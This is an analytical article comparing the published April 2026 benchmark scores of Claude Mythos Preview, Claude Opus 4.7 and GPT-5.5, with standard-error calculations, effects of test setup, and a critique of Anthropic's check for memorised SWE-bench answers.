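# Claude Mythos Preview's benchmark scores compared with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5

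## Which three models are compared, and what did each score?

Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 are large language models from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 is one from OpenAI. The companies announced all three between 7 and 23 April 2026, and published scores on standard tests with each announcement. Anyone with a paid account could try Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, so everyone else had to judge it mainly by its published scores.

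### The three models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with a security programme built around it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also have access. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn many of them into working attacks with little human help. Anthropic chose to restrict access because it feared that a general release would help attackers as well as defenders. According to its *System Card* (2026), this decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks.

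Partners initially shared up to $100 million in free usage. Beyond that, Anthropic set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Input tokens are the text the customer sends, and output tokens are the text the model writes, including its thinking.

Opus 4.7 followed on 16 April, open to all customers through Anthropic's own products and three large cloud services. It cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a fifth of the Mythos Preview price and the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The same input can still cost more than it did on Opus 4.6, because Opus 4.7 splits text into tokens differently and can use up to 1.35 times as many. In the launch post, Anthropic called Opus 4.7 "less broadly capable" than Mythos Preview. It is unusual for a company to launch a flagship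 by pointing to a better model it will not sell, and Axios put the admission in its headline, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*.

GPT-5.5 was the last of the three to be released, on 23 April. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced it for paying users of ChatGPT and of Codex, the company's programming tool. Developers could build on it from the next day, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. OpenAI also sold GPT-5.5 Pro, which the system card (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the same underlying model run with parallel test-time compute, meaning extra computation that runs side by side while the model works on an answer. GPT-5.5 Pro cost $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens, more than Mythos Preview.

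All three models have since had successors. In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5, an upgrade of Mythos Preview for restricted use, and Fable 5, the same model with added safeguards for the general public, both priced at $10 and $50. Their November successors, Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Fable 5.2, both cost $8 and $40 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), about a third of the Mythos Preview price. The scores below therefore describe the field as of April 2026.

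### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Developers publish many of these scores in a system card, a document covering a model's capability and safety tests, and repeat the best-known ones on the launch page.

Some benchmarks only require the model to answer questions. Others require it to edit files, run programs or search the web, which it can only do through a harness, the software that gives a model tools, runs its commands and returns the results. The same model can score higher with a good harness than with a clumsy one.

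Reasoning effort matters in a similar way. This setting controls how much a model thinks before it answers, with levels such as high, xhigh ("extra high") and max. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview at max for most of its tests. OpenAI ran its GPT models at xhigh, in a research environment whose output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. Opus 4.7 also has an xhigh level, between high and max, but the two companies' models may not think for equally long at that level.

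Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves when each attempt is scored on its own. Anthropic usually ran Mythos Preview through a whole benchmark five times and averaged the results. The average is still a pass@1 score, because a success in one run doesn't cancel a failure in another, but it varies less than the score from a single run.

Testers who try to follow the same procedure can still get different scores. MathArena, an outside project that grades models on mathematics contests, gave Opus 4.6 47.0% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Anthropic adopted MathArena's grading method, ran the same model on the same contest and got 42.3%. Some variation is natural because the contest has only six problems, but it suggests that a one-point difference between two companies' models may not reflect a real difference in ability.

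Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. Memorisation is reproducing an answer seen in training instead of working it out. Contamination does not always lead to memorisation, as Anthropic's tests on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, illustrate. Anthropic found most of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs in its training text. It then altered 100 of the items by hand so that the correct answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview did better on the altered items than on the originals, which is evidence against memorisation. Anthropic could not easily write such variants for MMMU-Pro, another image-based test, and it withheld the Mythos Preview result. OpenAI published a GPT-5.5 score (81.2% without tools), but the three models cannot be compared on MMMU-Pro without a score for Mythos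 Preview.

A test is saturated when the top scores are so near its ceiling that it no longer separates models. A small gap on such a test is weak evidence that one model is better.

### Who compared what with what

No document from April 2026 reports testing all three models together, partly because Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were not yet out when Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card on 7 April. Anthropic instead compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For most of the rival models, it took the figures from the developers' system cards or public leaderboards rather than running the tests itself.

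Nine days later, Anthropic published a chart comparing Opus 4.7 with the same three older models and Mythos Preview. This is the only place where a developer compared Mythos Preview with either of the other two models discussed here. The chart is an image, but Zeeb copied out most of its figures in *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained*.

OpenAI's table of 23 April covers GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Pro, their two predecessors, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It omits Mythos Preview, although Anthropic's scores had been public for more than two weeks. So neither company compared GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, and the only comparisons come from others who combined the two sets of scores. Buntz (2026) published one, *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos*, on the day GPT-5.5 came out, and warned that the comparison was imprecise.

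OpenAI also seems to have taken its Opus 4.7 figures from Anthropic. On seven of the eight rows in the table below, its Opus 4.7 number matches the one in Zeeb's copy of Anthropic's chart to the decimal, which would be very unlikely if OpenAI had rerun the tests. So in effect, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI tested GPT-5.5. This means that comparing either Claude model with GPT-5.5 also brings in any differences in the harness, effort and tools the two companies used, while comparing the Claude models with each other does not.

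### The scores

All three models have a published score on seven benchmarks, one of which comes in two versions:

- SWE-bench Pro: 731 problems from real, actively maintained software projects, which the model has to fix in the code.
- Terminal-Bench 2.0: 89 practical jobs that the model has to finish by typing commands into a terminal.
- Humanity's Last Exam: 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, with or without tools such as web search.
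- CyberGym: 1,507 known security flaws in open-source software, which the model has to reproduce from a short description.
- OSWorld-Verified: everyday computer tasks, such as editing documents and managing files, with mouse and keyboard.
- GPQA Diamond: 198 multiple-choice science questions that experts in the field get right and most other people do not.
- BrowseComp: questions whose answers are on the open web but hard to find.

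The table gives the percentage scores. A dash means that OpenAI reported no figure for GPT-5.5 Pro.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8 | 64.3 | 58.6 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.0 | 69.4 | 82.7 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.8 | 46.9 | 41.4 | 43.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7 | 54.7 | 52.2 | 57.2 |
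| CyberGym | 83.1 | 73.1 | 81.8 | – |
| OSWorld-Verified | 79.6 | 78.0 | 78.7 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.5 | 94.2 | 93.6 | – |
| BrowseComp | 86.9 | 79.3 | 84.4 | 90.1 |

Anthropic's card gives Mythos Preview's CyberGym score only as a rounded 0.83; the more precise figure in the table comes from coverage of the Opus 4.7 launch by gentic.news (2026). The GPQA Diamond score is 94.5 in the card's summary table, 94.55 in its text and 94.6 in Zeeb's copy of the later chart, presumably the same result rounded differently. The computer use score of 79.6 is listed under OSWorld in the card and under OSWorld-Verified in the later chart. Anthropic also published a much higher Terminal-Bench score for Mythos Preview, 92.1%, from a run with corrected tasks and longer time limits.

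Excluding GPT-5.5 Pro, Mythos Preview has the top score in seven of the eight rows. It leads the next model by 13.5 points on SWE-bench Pro and by about 10 points on both versions of Humanity's Last Exam. Its other leads are 2.5 points on BrowseComp, 1.3 on CyberGym, 0.9 on OSWorld-Verified and 0.3 on GPQA Diamond. Chance or setup could account for several of these smaller leads. GPT-5.5 leads on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 0.7 points.

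GPT-5.5 Pro beats Mythos Preview by 3.2 points on BrowseComp and cuts its lead on Humanity's Last Exam with tools from 10 points to 7.5. On the same exam without tools, GPT-5.5 Pro still scores below Opus 4.7.

Opus 4.7 is the runner-up to Mythos Preview on software repair and both sets of expert questions, and GPT-5.5 is the runner-up on command-line work, security, computer use and web search. Each of the two public models outscores the other in four of the eight rows, and Buntz called them "neck and neck".

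The older models in Anthropic's card show where the publicly available models improved in those two weeks. On 7 April, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.4 by 6.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. GPT-5.5 erased that lead by scoring 7.6 points higher than GPT-5.4. It also gained 3.7 points on OSWorld-Verified, nearly matching Mythos Preview, but only 0.9 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.1 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Opus 4.7 improved more on SWE-bench Pro, scoring 10.9 points above Opus 4.6, but was still well behind Mythos Preview. On BrowseComp, it scored 79.3%, down from 83.7% for Opus 4.6.

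The eight rows also cover only the tests that both companies chose to report, which nobody designed as a fair sample of what the models can do. Anthropic published scores for both Claude models on SWE-bench Verified, an easier relative of SWE-bench Pro (93.9% for Mythos Preview, 87.6% for Opus 4.7), but OpenAI's launch table doesn't include that test. OpenAI reported several tests that are missing from the Mythos Preview results table. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 on some of them, scoring 35.4% to 22.9% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 85.0% to 75.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Opus 4.7 won others, such as FinanceAgent, a test of financial analysis, by 64.4% to 60.0%. The April launch documents give no way to tell how Mythos Preview would have placed on any of these.

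## Which gaps are too large to be chance or setup?

Mythos Preview's leads over GPT-5.5 range from 0.9 points on OSWorld-Verified to 19.2 on SWE-bench Pro. Part of a lead could be luck, because a benchmark has a limited number of tasks and they may happen to suit one model. Setup could also contribute, because OpenAI and Anthropic ran their tests differently. A short formula gives a fair estimate of the effect of luck. There is no such formula for setup, but testers have run the same model in two ways in a few cases, and the differences roughly show how much setup can change a score.

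### Chance

Suppose a benchmark has *n* tasks and a model solves a share *p* of them. With different tasks of the same kind, the model would have scored a little higher or lower. The standard error is the typical size of that shift:

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Mythos Preview solved 77.8% of the 731 problems in SWE-bench Pro. The standard error of that score is √(0.778 × 0.222 / 731), or 1.54 percentage points. GPT-5.5 solved 58.6%, with a standard error of 1.82 points. Both scores have sampling error, so the standard error of the gap between them is √(1.54² + 1.82²), or about 2.4 points. The gap is 19.2 points, eight times its standard error.

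A common rule is to take a gap seriously once it exceeds two standard errors. If two models were equally good, a gap that large would still turn up about one time in twenty.

The table gives each gap in percentage points, with its standard error in brackets. A minus sign means the second model in the column heading scored higher.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Mythos Preview minus GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview minus Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 minus GPT-5.5 |
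| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 19.2 (2.4) | 13.5 (2.3) | 5.7 (2.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | −0.7 (5.7) | 12.6 (6.4) | −13.3 (6.3) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 2,500 | 15.4 (1.4) | 9.9 (1.4) | 5.5 (1.4) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 2,500 | 12.5 (1.4) | 10.0 (1.4) | 2.5 (1.4) |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | 1.3 (1.4) | 10.0 (1.5) | −8.7 (1.5) |
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 | 0.9 (3.0) | 1.6 (3.0) | −0.7 (3.0) |

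The figure of 369 tasks in OSWorld-Verified comes from gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. If there were ten fewer tasks, the standard errors would change by less than a tenth of a point.

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by eight to eleven standard errors on SWE-bench Pro and both versions of Humanity's Last Exam, far more than chance would explain. The gaps on Terminal-Bench, CyberGym and OSWorld-Verified are all smaller than one standard error. Against Opus 4.7, it has a clear lead on CyberGym as well.

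The 12.6-point gap between the two Claude models on Terminal-Bench is only two standard errors, because the benchmark has just 89 tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the similar-sized gap on SWE-bench Pro. The table contains 18 comparisons, and even if all three models were equally good, about one comparison would reach two standard errors by chance. Opus 4.7's 5.7-point lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro is 2.2 standard errors, so it could also be due to chance.

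Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, runs a leaderboard that can be used to check the standard-error formula. Morph, a software vendor that summarises the leaderboard, gives margins of 3.1 to 3.6 points either side of the top scores. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, which the formula puts at 3.6 points for a model that solves 59% of 731 problems.

### Why these standard errors are rough

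The formula combines two sources of luck: which tasks the benchmark contains, and whether a model succeeds on a particular attempt at a task it solves only some of the time. Averaging five runs, as Anthropic usually did for Mythos Preview, reduces only the second.

How much repeating the test reduces the error depends on the tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the formula gives Mythos Preview's score a standard error of 4.1 points. Averaging five runs would leave that unchanged if the model solved some tasks every time and failed the rest every time, but would divide it by √5, to 1.8 points, if the model had the same 82% chance on every task. The actual standard error is between these two figures.

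Chance in single attempts can still visibly change a score. On SWE-bench Multimodal, a relative of SWE-bench Pro that adds images, Mythos Preview's five runs ranged from 56.4% to 61.4%. Anthropic noted that scores varied less from run to run on the other SWE-bench tests.

The public Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists much smaller margins than the formula gives. For version 2.1, it lists GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness at 83.4%, plus or minus 2.2 points, where the formula would give nearly 8. Snorkel AI, a data company with its own page on the benchmark, describes such margins as 95% confidence intervals. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* says they cover only run-to-run variation, which is how much the score would change if the same model tried the same 89 tasks again. If so, that would explain the difference. The smaller margin is right for comparing models on those tasks, but comparing them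 on command-line work in general requires the larger one.

The formula also treats the two models' results as unrelated, although both models are tested on the same tasks. A task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and comparing the models task by task cancels out the effect of this shared difficulty.

Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.7 by 12.6 points on Terminal-Bench, or about 11 of the 89 tasks. If the two models' successes were unrelated, their results would differ on about 33 tasks, with 22 solved only by Mythos Preview and 11 only by Opus 4.7. The standard error of the gap would then be 6.4 points, making the gap about two standard errors. Two models from the same company probably differ on far fewer tasks. At the other extreme, Mythos Preview would solve every task that Opus 4.7 does and 11 more. The standard error would then be 3.5 points, and the gap would be more than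 three standard errors. I would guess that the gap is real, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm it.

The same reasoning applies to CyberGym, where Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by about 20 tasks out of 1,507. If there were only 100 tasks that only one model solved, and Mythos Preview solved 60 of those, its lead would be two standard errors. The formula therefore shows that the totals can't separate the two models on CyberGym, not that the models are equal. The case for a real difference is weaker on OSWorld-Verified, where Mythos Preview leads by about three tasks, and on Terminal-Bench, where GPT-5.5 leads by less than one.

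Some task-by-task data exists for the two public models. Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, has a public site with job records showing five attempts per task. On one task, writing a statistical sampling program, Opus 4.7 succeeded in three of five attempts in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in all five in Codex. Anthropic published only totals for Mythos Preview.

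However, the true standard error on SWE-bench Pro may be larger than estimated, because many of its 731 problems come from the same software projects. A model that copes well with one project may solve several of its problems together, so the 731 problems give less information than unrelated ones would. Even if the standard errors were twice as large, Mythos Preview's lead would still be four standard errors over GPT-5.5 and nearly three over Opus 4.7.

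Neither company gave standard errors for the April scores in the table. Anthropic has since begun to publish some. With the later Opus 5.5, it gave a standard error of 3.5 to 5 points for each model on Terminal-Bench-Science, a scientific offshoot of Terminal-Bench.

### Effort, trials and tools

Most of Mythos Preview's scores come from five runs at max effort, but on CyberGym the model tried each task once, at default effort and with its normal thinking switched off. It could still reason between steps using a "think" tool. Its CyberGym score therefore doesn't come from the heavy thinking used for most of its other results.

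OpenAI tested its GPT models at xhigh and did not report how many times it ran each test. If it ran each test once, the GPT-5.5 scores have the full standard error from the formula, while most of the Mythos Preview scores have somewhat less.

The settings for Opus 4.7 varied by test. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic averaged five attempts per task for both Claude models, but it ran Mythos Preview at max effort and Opus 4.7 with thinking disabled. Their 12.6-point gap therefore also includes a difference in setup. It is hard to tell whether that difference widens or narrows the gap. Thinking usually helps, but it also uses up time on a test with strict time limits, and Anthropic may have disabled it because Opus 4.7 scored better that way.

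On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Opus 4.7 ran at max effort and scored 54.7%. Its system card also gives the scores at lower levels: 55.4% at xhigh, 53.2% at high, 48.4% at medium and 43.0% at low. Raising the effort level improved scores a great deal up to the "high" setting and hardly at all after that. The small drop from xhigh to max is well within what chance could produce. If GPT-5.5 behaves similarly, running it at xhigh while Mythos Preview ran at max should have put it at little disadvantage on this exam.

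GPT-5.5 Pro is a more direct test of the effect of extra computation, which added 5.0 points on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and only 1.7 without them. Mythos Preview was still more than five standard errors ahead on both versions, so a modest change in effort seems unlikely to close the gap.

On some long tasks, the effort level matters much more. Vending-Bench has a model run a simulated vending business and scores it by the money it ends up with. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, by thezvi, reports that Opus 4.7 made $10,937, but only $7,971 at high effort. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had made $8,018, so the effort level decided which model came out ahead.

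The harness can matter as much. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, lists Terminal-Bench scores for each pair of model and harness. GPT-5.5, for example, scores about five points lower on version 2.1 outside OpenAI's harness.

Even changing the settings within a harness can move a score. Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on CyberGym, rounded to 67% in the Mythos Preview card. Nine days after that card, Anthropic raised the score to 73.8% because it had changed its harness settings to draw out more of the model's security ability. The model itself was unchanged, and the 7.2-point gain is more than five times Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 on the same test.

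Anthropic revised Opus 4.6's CyberGym score but not Mythos Preview's, so Mythos Preview's score probably comes from the old settings. If Opus 4.7 ran with the new settings, the 10-point gap between them, if anything, understates Mythos Preview's lead.

### Who ran the tests

A developer is likely to get a higher score from its own model than an outsider would. It knows which settings suit the model and often has a harness built around it. Its engineers will also look harder for a fault when the score is disappointing than when it is good. This can happen without any cheating, and a good score under favourable conditions still shows what the model can do. But the comparison favours the developer's model if the rival is tested less carefully.

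Anthropic's run of GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench shows how large the effect can be. OpenAI had reported 75.1%, but Anthropic got 68.3% under the benchmark's standard limits, even though it seems to have used OpenAI's Codex harness. Anthropic's results table uses OpenAI's higher number, which gives Mythos Preview a lead of 6.9 points over GPT-5.4. With Anthropic's own measurement, the lead would have been 13.7 points.

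Anthropic could also no longer reproduce the best published results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, or even the results it got itself in February. Some of the variation between testers may therefore have causes other than favouritism.

SWE-bench Pro scores seem to depend less on who runs the test. Scale AI runs every model through the same harness, and its results for two older models were close to the developers' own. GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% on Scale's leaderboard and 57.7% in OpenAI's table, while Opus 4.6 scored 51.9% on the leaderboard and 53.4% in Anthropic's card.

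These differences are small, but they add up when the two companies' models are compared. GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures and by 7.2 in Scale's. If GPT-5.5 gained the same 3 points or so on the Claude models, Mythos Preview would still lead it by about 16 points, but Opus 4.7's lead would be halved to less than 3. As of September 2026, Opus 4.6 still had the highest Claude score on Scale's leaderboard, so Scale had not directly confirmed Mythos Preview's result.

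Anthropic tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, so each model's scores are biased in its favor. These biases may largely cancel out, or one company may have tuned its setup more than the other. On Terminal-Bench and CyberGym, a difference of only a point or two between the biases would be enough to reverse the order of the two models, and changes in setup have moved scores on both tests by much more than that.

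## Does memorisation explain the lead at repairing software?

Mythos Preview's leads on SWE-bench Pro, 13.5 points over Opus 4.7 and 19.2 over GPT-5.5, are too large to be chance, but memorisation might explain them. The problems come from public software projects, and the developers' fixes are on the internet. A model trained on a fix could reproduce it without being any better at repairing software.

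Anthropic checked for memorisation and concluded that it does not explain the improvement. The check has weaknesses, but memorisation could explain the whole lead only if it were very widespread and the check missed almost all of it. It more likely explains part of the lead.

### How a task works

Each task comes from a real software project in which someone reported a bug or asked for a feature, in a text known as an issue, and a developer changed the code to address it. The model gets the issue and the repository, which is the project's whole collection of code, as it was just before that change. It explores the repository, edits the files and submits its edits as a patch, a list of lines to add and remove.

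A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other set already passed, and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch counts as a success only if it passes every test in both sets, according to *What is SWE-bench Pro* by the software vendor Verdent. The reference solution, known as the gold patch, is the original developers' fix.

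Augment Code's *Auggie tops SWE-bench Pro* describes a typical task, which involves how Ansible, a tool for managing servers, handles BCrypt, a method of scrambling passwords. The relevant code runs through several layers, and most AI agents stopped at the top one. The fix belonged in a low-level function that a hidden test called directly. A model could pass by searching the repository thoroughly or by remembering where the real fix went, and it would get the same score either way.

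### Why SWE-bench Pro should be harder to memorise

SWE-bench Verified is the older of the two benchmarks. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of the original SWE-bench (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three assigned to each, and kept 500. All 500 come from 12 open-source Python projects.

By early 2026, many models had memorised some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 prompted three other models about each task, over up to 15 turns, to elicit what they had memorised. All three reproduced the fix or the exact problem text for some tasks. Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the fix when given only a task's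 ID. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

SWE-bench Pro is a separate set of problems, despite the similar name. Scale AI collected 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories and published 731 of them. The April scores all come from those 731, which span Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The average fix changes 107 lines across about four files, according to devtake's *OpenAI retires SWE-bench Verified*.

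Scale AI tried to limit contamination by drawing the public tasks from code under strong copyleft licences, such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*, a newsletter's statistical study of the model, says that such code is less likely to appear in training data. AI companies have a legal reason to leave it out, but it is still on the open web, where crawlers can collect it.

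The precaution seems to have helped with earlier models. When OpenAI checked for memorised answers on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases than on Verified, and no model could recite a complete gold patch. But OpenAI did this in February, before Mythos Preview came out.

### What Anthropic checked

Anthropic ran its memorisation check on SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, a version that covers nine programming languages. It compared Mythos Preview with two older models, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. The check has four steps:

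1. A copy of Claude, acting as an auditor, compares each patch with the gold patch and gives a probability from 0 to 1 that the model had memorised the answer. It looks for identical code where other approaches would have worked, and for distinctive comments that match the original. Its instructions are to ignore any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway.
2. A simpler program looks for comments that substantially match those in the gold patch word for word.
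3. If either tool flags any attempt by any of the models, Anthropic removes that problem for all of them.
4. Anthropic recalculates every model's score on the remaining problems. It repeats this for every cut-off between 0 and 1, because nobody knows which probability should count as memorisation.

Anthropic chose a reference cut-off of 0.7 to catch as many memorised answers as possible, even if the filter also flags some that weren't memorised. At that setting the filter removes 8–15% of the problems, depending on the benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Pro the lead is 24.4 points before filtering, so at least about 21 would remain. Mythos Preview also stays well ahead at every other cut-off, although the results become erratic at the strictest ones, where fewer than about 30 problems are left.

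The removal rule also removes problems that only an older model had memorised. Removing a problem that only Opus 4.6 had memorised takes a pass away from Opus 4.6, which if anything makes Mythos Preview's lead larger. Anthropic calls the rule conservative, meaning that it works against Mythos Preview, because it removes these problems, but that argument doesn't hold for the lead.

Anthropic found some signs of memorisation on all three benchmarks. In one case the model worked out, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch and reproduced the patch's helper functions exactly.

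The problems the auditor flags as suspicious are harder than average for the two older models but not for Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of them. The same pattern could appear without memorisation if the auditor is more likely to flag long, unusual solutions and a stronger model solves more of the problems that need them.

### What the check implies for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5

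The published check doesn't cover Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, it wrote that its memorisation screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held when those problems were excluded. It didn't publish the scores without those problems or compare Opus 4.7 with Mythos Preview on the remaining ones.

A deliberately harsh calculation shows roughly how much the filter could affect Mythos Preview's other two leads. Mythos Preview solved about 569 of the 731 problems, and a filter that removes 8–15% would remove 58 to 110 problems. Suppose Mythos Preview passed all of those only because it had memorised them, while the public models had memorised nothing. Its score would fall to between 63% and 70%, which is still above GPT-5.5's 58.6%, but the lower end is just below Opus 4.7's 64.3%.

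The real effect is probably much smaller. A model that has seen an answer could often have solved the problem without it, and the public models have probably memorised some answers too. This is especially likely for Opus 4.7, because Anthropic presumably trained it on much of the same text. But the calculation covers only the problems that the auditor flagged, and the main criticism of Anthropic's check is that the auditor may have missed many more.

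### How much could the auditor have missed?

K. Matthew Dupree, a critic whose argument Point Estimate summarises, wrote a short program that simulates Anthropic's check for memorisation. In his simulation, all of the new model's gains come from memory and the auditor is sometimes wrong. The check can still consistently clear the model of memorisation, even though the model has become no better at solving problems.

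Suppose an old model solves 50 problems out of 100. A new model solves the same 50 and gets 25 more from memory, so it leads by 25 points. If an auditor catches only five of the memorised answers and removes those problems, 95 remain. The old model has solved 50 of them (53%) and the new one 70 (74%). The lead has shrunk by only 4 points, to 21, although all of it came from memory.

An auditor that removed problems at random would leave the lead almost unchanged at any cut-off, which would look even more reassuring than Anthropic's result. The stability that Anthropic emphasises is therefore good evidence against memorisation only if the auditor works. Anthropic could have measured how well it works by training a model on some of the answers and counting how many the auditor caught, but it gives no error rate and says only that its detectors are imperfect.

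Mythos Preview solved about 178 more problems on SWE-bench Pro than Opus 4.6. If all of those solutions came from memory, a drop of at most 3.5 points means that the filter caught no more than 38 to 48 of them, depending on how many problems it removed in total. The auditor would then have missed at least 130, or nearly three-quarters, despite having the gold patch for comparison and a cut-off chosen to catch as many as possible.

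The auditor is unlikely to have missed so much word-for-word copying, but looser recall would be easier to miss. A model may remember which file the fix went into, or what the developers called a new function, and write the rest itself. The resulting patch may look no more like the gold patch than one written without any recall.

Point Estimate suggests a more direct test: asking the model for the solution without showing it the code, or giving it the first sentence of a problem and asking for the rest. OpenAI's questioning in February was similar. Anthropic mentions no such test of Mythos Preview in its account of the check, but says the model made similar gains on internal benchmarks that are in nobody's training data. Scores on those benchmarks would be the best evidence against memorisation, but the account doesn't include any.

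### Two oddities in the chart

Anthropic published the results of its check as a chart, from which Point Estimate measured the auditor's ratings. The median probability of memorisation was about 42% on SWE-bench Pro and 35% on SWE-bench Verified. One would expect SWE-bench Pro to have the lower median, given how Scale AI chose its problems and how much less contamination OpenAI found on them. Point Estimate concludes that either Mythos Preview's training data contained more of SWE-bench Pro than expected, or the auditor's ratings are unreliable.

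Unreliable ratings seem more likely. Each problem's rating appears to be the highest that any attempt by any of the models received, so a single odd attempt can raise it, even if that attempt wasn't Mythos Preview's. SWE-bench Pro also reveals more about the intended solution. Its tasks list requirements that often describe how the gold patch works, according to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong. A model that follows such requirements will write code resembling the gold patch even if it has never seen that patch. The auditor that rates the attempts is supposed to discount this overlap, but it may not do so fully.

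If that is the explanation, the ratings are a poor guide to which problems Mythos Preview memorised, and the whole check depends on those ratings. A median of 42% would then not mean that the model memorised SWE-bench Pro.

The chart is also inconsistent with Anthropic's results table. At a cut-off of 1 the filter removes nothing, so each model's score on the chart should equal its published score, and according to the caption it does. But Mythos Preview's line for SWE-bench Pro ends at about 84.8%, 7 points above the published 77.8%. A Reddit user noticed this discrepancy. Point Estimate found none as large on the other two benchmarks.

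A seven-point difference is about 51 problems, too many to be explained by rounding. Anthropic may have drawn the chart from a different set of attempts, perhaps with another harness or an earlier version of the model, or it may have made a plotting mistake. In the same part of the card, Anthropic calls one of the older models Sonnet 4.5 in one place and Sonnet 4.6 elsewhere, so a mistake is plausible.

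Anthropic does not seem to have explained the difference. It issued a corrected card on 8 April, but none of the four corrections it listed there concerns this chart. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an outside summary of the card, mentions further corrections on 14 April and still gives 77.8%. Anthropic repeated that figure when it launched Opus 4.7 two days later, so 77.8% is almost certainly the score it considers correct.

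The discrepancy is little reason to doubt the lead, since the higher figure would widen it. However, Anthropic may have run its memorisation check on different attempts from the ones that produced the published score.

### How did Mythos Preview pass flawed tests?

SWE-bench Verified allows a check for memorisation that doesn't rely on Anthropic's auditor. OpenAI's February audit covered 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which they judged extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or person to solve.

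In 49 of the 82, the hidden tests require details the issue doesn't mention. One issue is a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use the type labels programmers attach to variables. The tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for extra features. One problem comes from a change that fixed three bugs in sympy, a mathematics library. The issue describes only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three.

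Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on the 500 problems, which leaves only about 30 failures. Even if every failure was on a flawed problem, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82. The same calculation works for the other Claude models:

| Model | Score on SWE-bench Verified (%) | Problems failed | Fewest flawed problems it can have passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 93.9 | about 30 | 51 |
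| Opus 4.7 | 87.6 | 62 | 20 |
| Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 96 | 0 |

Point Estimate says a model could fairly score at most 83.6%, the share of problems left after excluding the 82 flawed ones. It considers Mythos Preview's 93.9% hard to reconcile with Anthropic's conclusion about memorisation.

Some of these passes may not come from memorisation. OpenAI described the problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable, and a strong programmer could sometimes guess a function's name from the style of the surrounding code. The o3 model may also have solved some of the 82 problems occasionally, since OpenAI selected ones that it did not solve consistently. But guessing an unstated detail correctly on at least 51 problems would take a lot of luck.

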